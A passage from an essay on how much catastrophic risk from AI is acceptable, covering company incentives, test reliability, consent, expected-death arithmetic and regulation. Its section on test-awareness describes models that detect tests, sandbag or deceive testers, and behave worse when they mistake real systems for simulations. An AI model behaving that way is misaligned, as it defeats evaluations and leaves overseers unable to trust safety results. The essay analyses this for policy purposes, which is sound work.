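The same pressure exists inside companies. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have led to very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund note that this gave the company a reason not to declare the threshold crossed. A stricter limit on risk would strengthen that incentive unless outsiders made the estimates. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to protect staff who report violations and gives them more than one person to report to, which resembles the hotline that exposed hidden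 injuries at Alcoa. But in most cases the company still judges its own models.

### When a model suspects a test

Clean test results are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. In August 2025 Häggström wrote that recent experiments strongly suggested that the most advanced models were close to being able to deceive their testers. At the time, OpenAI's safety framework did not yet include tests for sandbagging, in which a model pretends to be less capable than it is. Anthropic also warns in its 2026 policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

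Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of trials and, as a worst case, never misbehaves in those trials. If 1,000 trials show no misbehaviour, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves outside tests. By the rule of three, those 40 rule out only misbehaviour rates above 7.5% in real situations, whereas 1,000 informative trials would rule out rates above 0.3%.

The real loss would probably be smaller, because a model can suspect a test without behaving differently. But if a new model breaks fewer rules than the last one and suspects tests more often, its developers can't easily tell whether it is safer or only behaves better when it suspects a test.

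The invented break-in illustrates the opposite problem, in which a model that mistakes real computers for part of a simulation may behave worse than if it knew they were real. A factory machine works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but workers sometimes behave differently, and AI models may too.

Häggström thinks this makes such testing circular. The results are trustworthy only if the model has neither the ability nor the inclination to deceive its testers, which is part of what the tests should establish. He also argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. These are good reasons not to accept clean results as proof that the risk is as low as one in a million. Testing is still useful, because a test that a model fails reveals a danger.

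### How much risk to accept

The best argument for a near-zero aim is that human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over AI, would leave no chance to learn from the mistake and try again. Sweden missed its road safety targets for 2000 and 2007, but it could build more barriers and make another attempt, and it did. People can also end a delay in AI development whenever they decide it has gone on long enough.

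The people at risk from AI have also not agreed to the risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The driver asks first, whereas AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. The Future of Life Institute also objects to the lack of broad public consent. Elvebakk's defence of accepting danger on the roads doesn't easily apply to AI, because drivers accept some risk for the sake of their own journeys.

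Häggström concedes that requiring consent can't mean giving every person a veto, because that would block any project that affects many people. He would prefer elections in which well-informed voters decide about AI risk. Consent then becomes an argument about who should set the limit on risk, and voters might set a much higher limit than Russell does.

Counting expected deaths also favours a very low limit. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, a terrible toll for one product. But Häggström doesn't treat this figure as decisive, because the same reasoning could make it wrong even to cross the street. If the calculation includes enough possible future people, even a chance of one in 10³⁰ corresponds to trillions of expected deaths.

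Supporters of an explicit limit reply that delay costs lives too. About 60 million people die in the world each year. Suppose that having advanced AI a year earlier would prevent 1% of one year's deaths, or 600,000. This equals the expected deaths from an extinction risk of

600,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0075%, or about one in 13,000

Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore accept a year's delay if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than this figure, which is about 7,500 times Russell's higher limit but far below Aaronson's 2%. Aaronson accepts that much risk because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other threats to its survival. How much risk is acceptable depends on how useful AI would be, how much a delay would reduce the risk and whether future generations count, and people disagree about all three.

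Stating a limit makes these disagreements explicit. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already accept some risk each time they release a model, usually without saying how much. Anthropic aims in its policy to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", which readers could take to mean anything from one in a hundred to one in a billion.

Some researchers doubt that AI needs such drastic measures. *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient to catastrophes. It argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Resilience helps with harms that people can recover from, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, but it helps less with a permanent loss of control. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely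 such a loss is.

AI regulation could combine a fixed limit with constant pressure to improve, as British safety law does. British regulators set one level above which a risk is unacceptable and a much lower one below which it needs no further action. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. For AI, Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the levels, and Russell also wants governments to set them for each type of harm. Regulators would then need to check companies' risk estimates or make their own, and they would need the power to stop a release.
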